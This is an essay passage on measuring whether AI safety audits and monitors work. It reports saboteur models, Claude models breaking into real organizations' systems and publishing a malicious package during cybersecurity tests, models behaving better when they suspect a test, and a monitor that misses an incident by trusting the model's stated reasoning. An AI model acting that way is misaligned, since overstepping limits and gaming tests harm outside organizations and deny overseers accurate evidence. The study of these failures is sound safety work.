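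The saboteur models were somewhat harder to catch because even the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones. If the auditor had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three. But the saboteurs also sometimes misbehaved in coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

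Three successes in three attempts is a small sample. If the true detection rate were only 37%, an auditor would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Bowman also knew the test might include saboteurs, and may have been more suspicious than an auditor who has just approved ten sound models in a row. Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage. They didn't test models that conceal their aims, make only mistakes that look honest, or behave well when they recognize an audit.

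### Four break-ins that the audits did not predict

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

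Anthropic concedes that its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. They had not included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Anthropic later wrote such a scenario and ran it with its usual auditing software. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The software could therefore bring out the behaviour once someone had thought of the situation, so the main gap was in the choice of scenarios.

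Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting legitimate obstacles, and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The employees' opinion was good evidence of what users would like, but little evidence of how the model would behave when a task was impossible.

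The checks then in place also did not flag the incidents promptly. One incident occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A July search of about 141,000 transcripts found the other three but missed a set of transcripts that included this one. Anthropic discovered it while gathering material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A capture-recapture estimate would suggest that no such incidents remain undetected, but both searches relied on AI reviewers and could have missed an incident that such reviewers tend to misread.

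Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through monitors it uses elsewhere:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
| Classifier that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions | Flagged the incident |

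This is unusually direct evidence of what different tools would have caught. It also shows why a replay needs to include ordinary cases. The cyberattack classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but they would also have stopped the legitimate exercise, because they react to the instructions to attack a target. Anthropic therefore doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests.

The offline monitor would probably have missed the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them. The reasoning helped with the internal research model, because the monitor reacted only when that model wrote that it had caused harm.

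A replay also can't show directly what a model would do after a block, so Anthropic restarted the models from the point of each block. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reliably catch the behaviour. It built them after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence than success on incidents the designers hadn't seen.

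Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the events as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The company later decided that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' stated beliefs. Self-reports from models, like those from auditors, are weak evidence for strong conclusions.

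### What other releases reveal

Interpretability tools now play a part in model releases too. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator used them to review transcripts of the automated audit, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had affected the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, up from 32% for Opus 5. Those percentages don't show how many cases someone reading only the transcripts would have missed. In the September assessment, interpretability added only weak evidence that a model's statements didn't match its internal state. Anthropic got its clearest results by editing the transcripts and rerunning the model.

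OpenAI checks its models with fixed tests, auditing agents, and monitoring of both training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The list doesn't show which faults one check finds and the others miss. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the document describing the model included a review by the UK institute. The Stack reported that the institute found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessors'. This is useful evidence about how much a monitor can detect, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI's monitors caught.

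METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies in its pilot. A risk assessment can draw on a company's safety tools without measuring what each tool contributes.

UK AISI tested whether several Claude models would sabotage research, and none did so unprompted. When sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. Anthropic audits the same models, so the two organizations could each list the faults they find before seeing the other's list, then compare the lists much as the bank compared its two groups.

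Any result from the field may also go out of date with the next model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor that caught most of one model's misconduct may therefore catch much less of its successor's.

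### Much more code, slightly more software

Labs that want to show a tool works often count whatever their software already records, such as transcripts read or warnings issued. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) show in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* how misleading such a count can be. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, using a before-and-after comparison with a control group. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately.

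| Measure | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 1,630% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Measured by lines of code alone, developers would appear to have become 17 times as productive. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They also found that the number of new apps had risen across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They can't tell from their data whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

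Their matching doesn't remove every difference between people who adopt a tool and people who don't. But they checked that the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

Even the number of releases doesn't measure quality. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor sped up for a while but built up more technical debt, meaning code that will be hard to maintain.

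Safety work has similar stages. Suppose Lantern lets auditors read nearly three times as many conversations. They might confirm only 50% more faults, because each fault still takes an hour to check, and engineers might fix only 30% more. The bank should report the increase in faults fixed and how serious those faults were, even though the increase in conversations read will be the easiest figure to obtain and the most impressive.

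### Models that suspect a test

Pre-release tests rely on a model behaving similarly after release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so the 96% figure doesn't show how much the tests understate misconduct. cheema complains that, for the Mythos 5.2 release, Anthropic measured how common this awareness was but gave little indication of how it changed the model's behaviour.

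A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also used only one kind of task, chosen because it had produced the most telling change in earlier work.

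A model's awareness of testing makes its faults hard for any reviewer to find. If the bank's chatbot behaves perfectly whenever a conversation looks like a test, reviewers will find nothing, with or without Lantern. Records from ordinary use are especially valuable in such cases.

In the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of an exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined a similar incident in the UK institute's testing. In simulations of it, Mythos 5 often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

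### What outsiders can check

Labs have real reasons for secrecy, so outsiders may have to check the evidence in private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

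This is much more than earlier reviewers had. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. But closer access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. Parts of METR's October study of Anthropic were redacted because, Anthropic said, they could help other AI developers move faster, though METR was free to say where its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence.

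Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside testing has limited value when evaluators can't verify that a model is safe and the company can ignore the results. That objection is about who decides on a release. Outsiders with good access could still establish whether a tool finds faults that people would otherwise miss.

Secrecy also makes selective publication hard to detect. Suppose ten companies each run a sound trial of a useless tool. There is about a 22% chance that at least one gets a statistically significant result in the tool's favour, and a company with such a result has the most reason to publish. If the companies announced their trials in advance, readers would know that the other trials had been run.

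Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for withholding the results of a counterfactual audit. The bank's table contains three known numbers and no information about how to attack the chatbot. A company could publish such counts by severity, and an outside evaluator with access to the transcripts could confirm that the faults were real and that the two groups had worked independently.

### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

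Randomly withholding a tool's flags seems hard to justify if the tool protects people. Suppose Lantern's flags let auditors stop 20 harmful replies a month from reaching customers. If the bank hides a random tenth of the flags for a month, about two more harmful replies will reach customers.

One answer is that the bank doesn't yet know whether Lantern prevents any harm. Medical researchers accept trials in which some patients go without a new treatment when there is real uncertainty about whether it works. Relying on an untested tool also harms people if it doesn't work, particularly if the bank has cut other checks because of it. This defence weakens as evidence for the tool grows, so the bank should decide beforehand what result would end the trial.

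Real uncertainty still doesn't justify every experiment. The bank shouldn't hide a warning that a customer may be suicidal, and an AI company shouldn't switch off a monitor that is the only barrier to irreversible damage. Reviewing the withheld cases a day later would limit slow harms such as bad financial advice, but would be too late for an emergency.

The other designs require less sacrifice. If the bank can train only two teams a month, introducing the tool in stages makes nobody wait longer than they would have anyway, and choosing the order at random is arguably fairer than favouring the keenest team. A replay withholds nothing from anyone. In an audit before release, one team can work without the tool while another uses it. This takes up a second team's time, but the company can act on every fault that either team finds.
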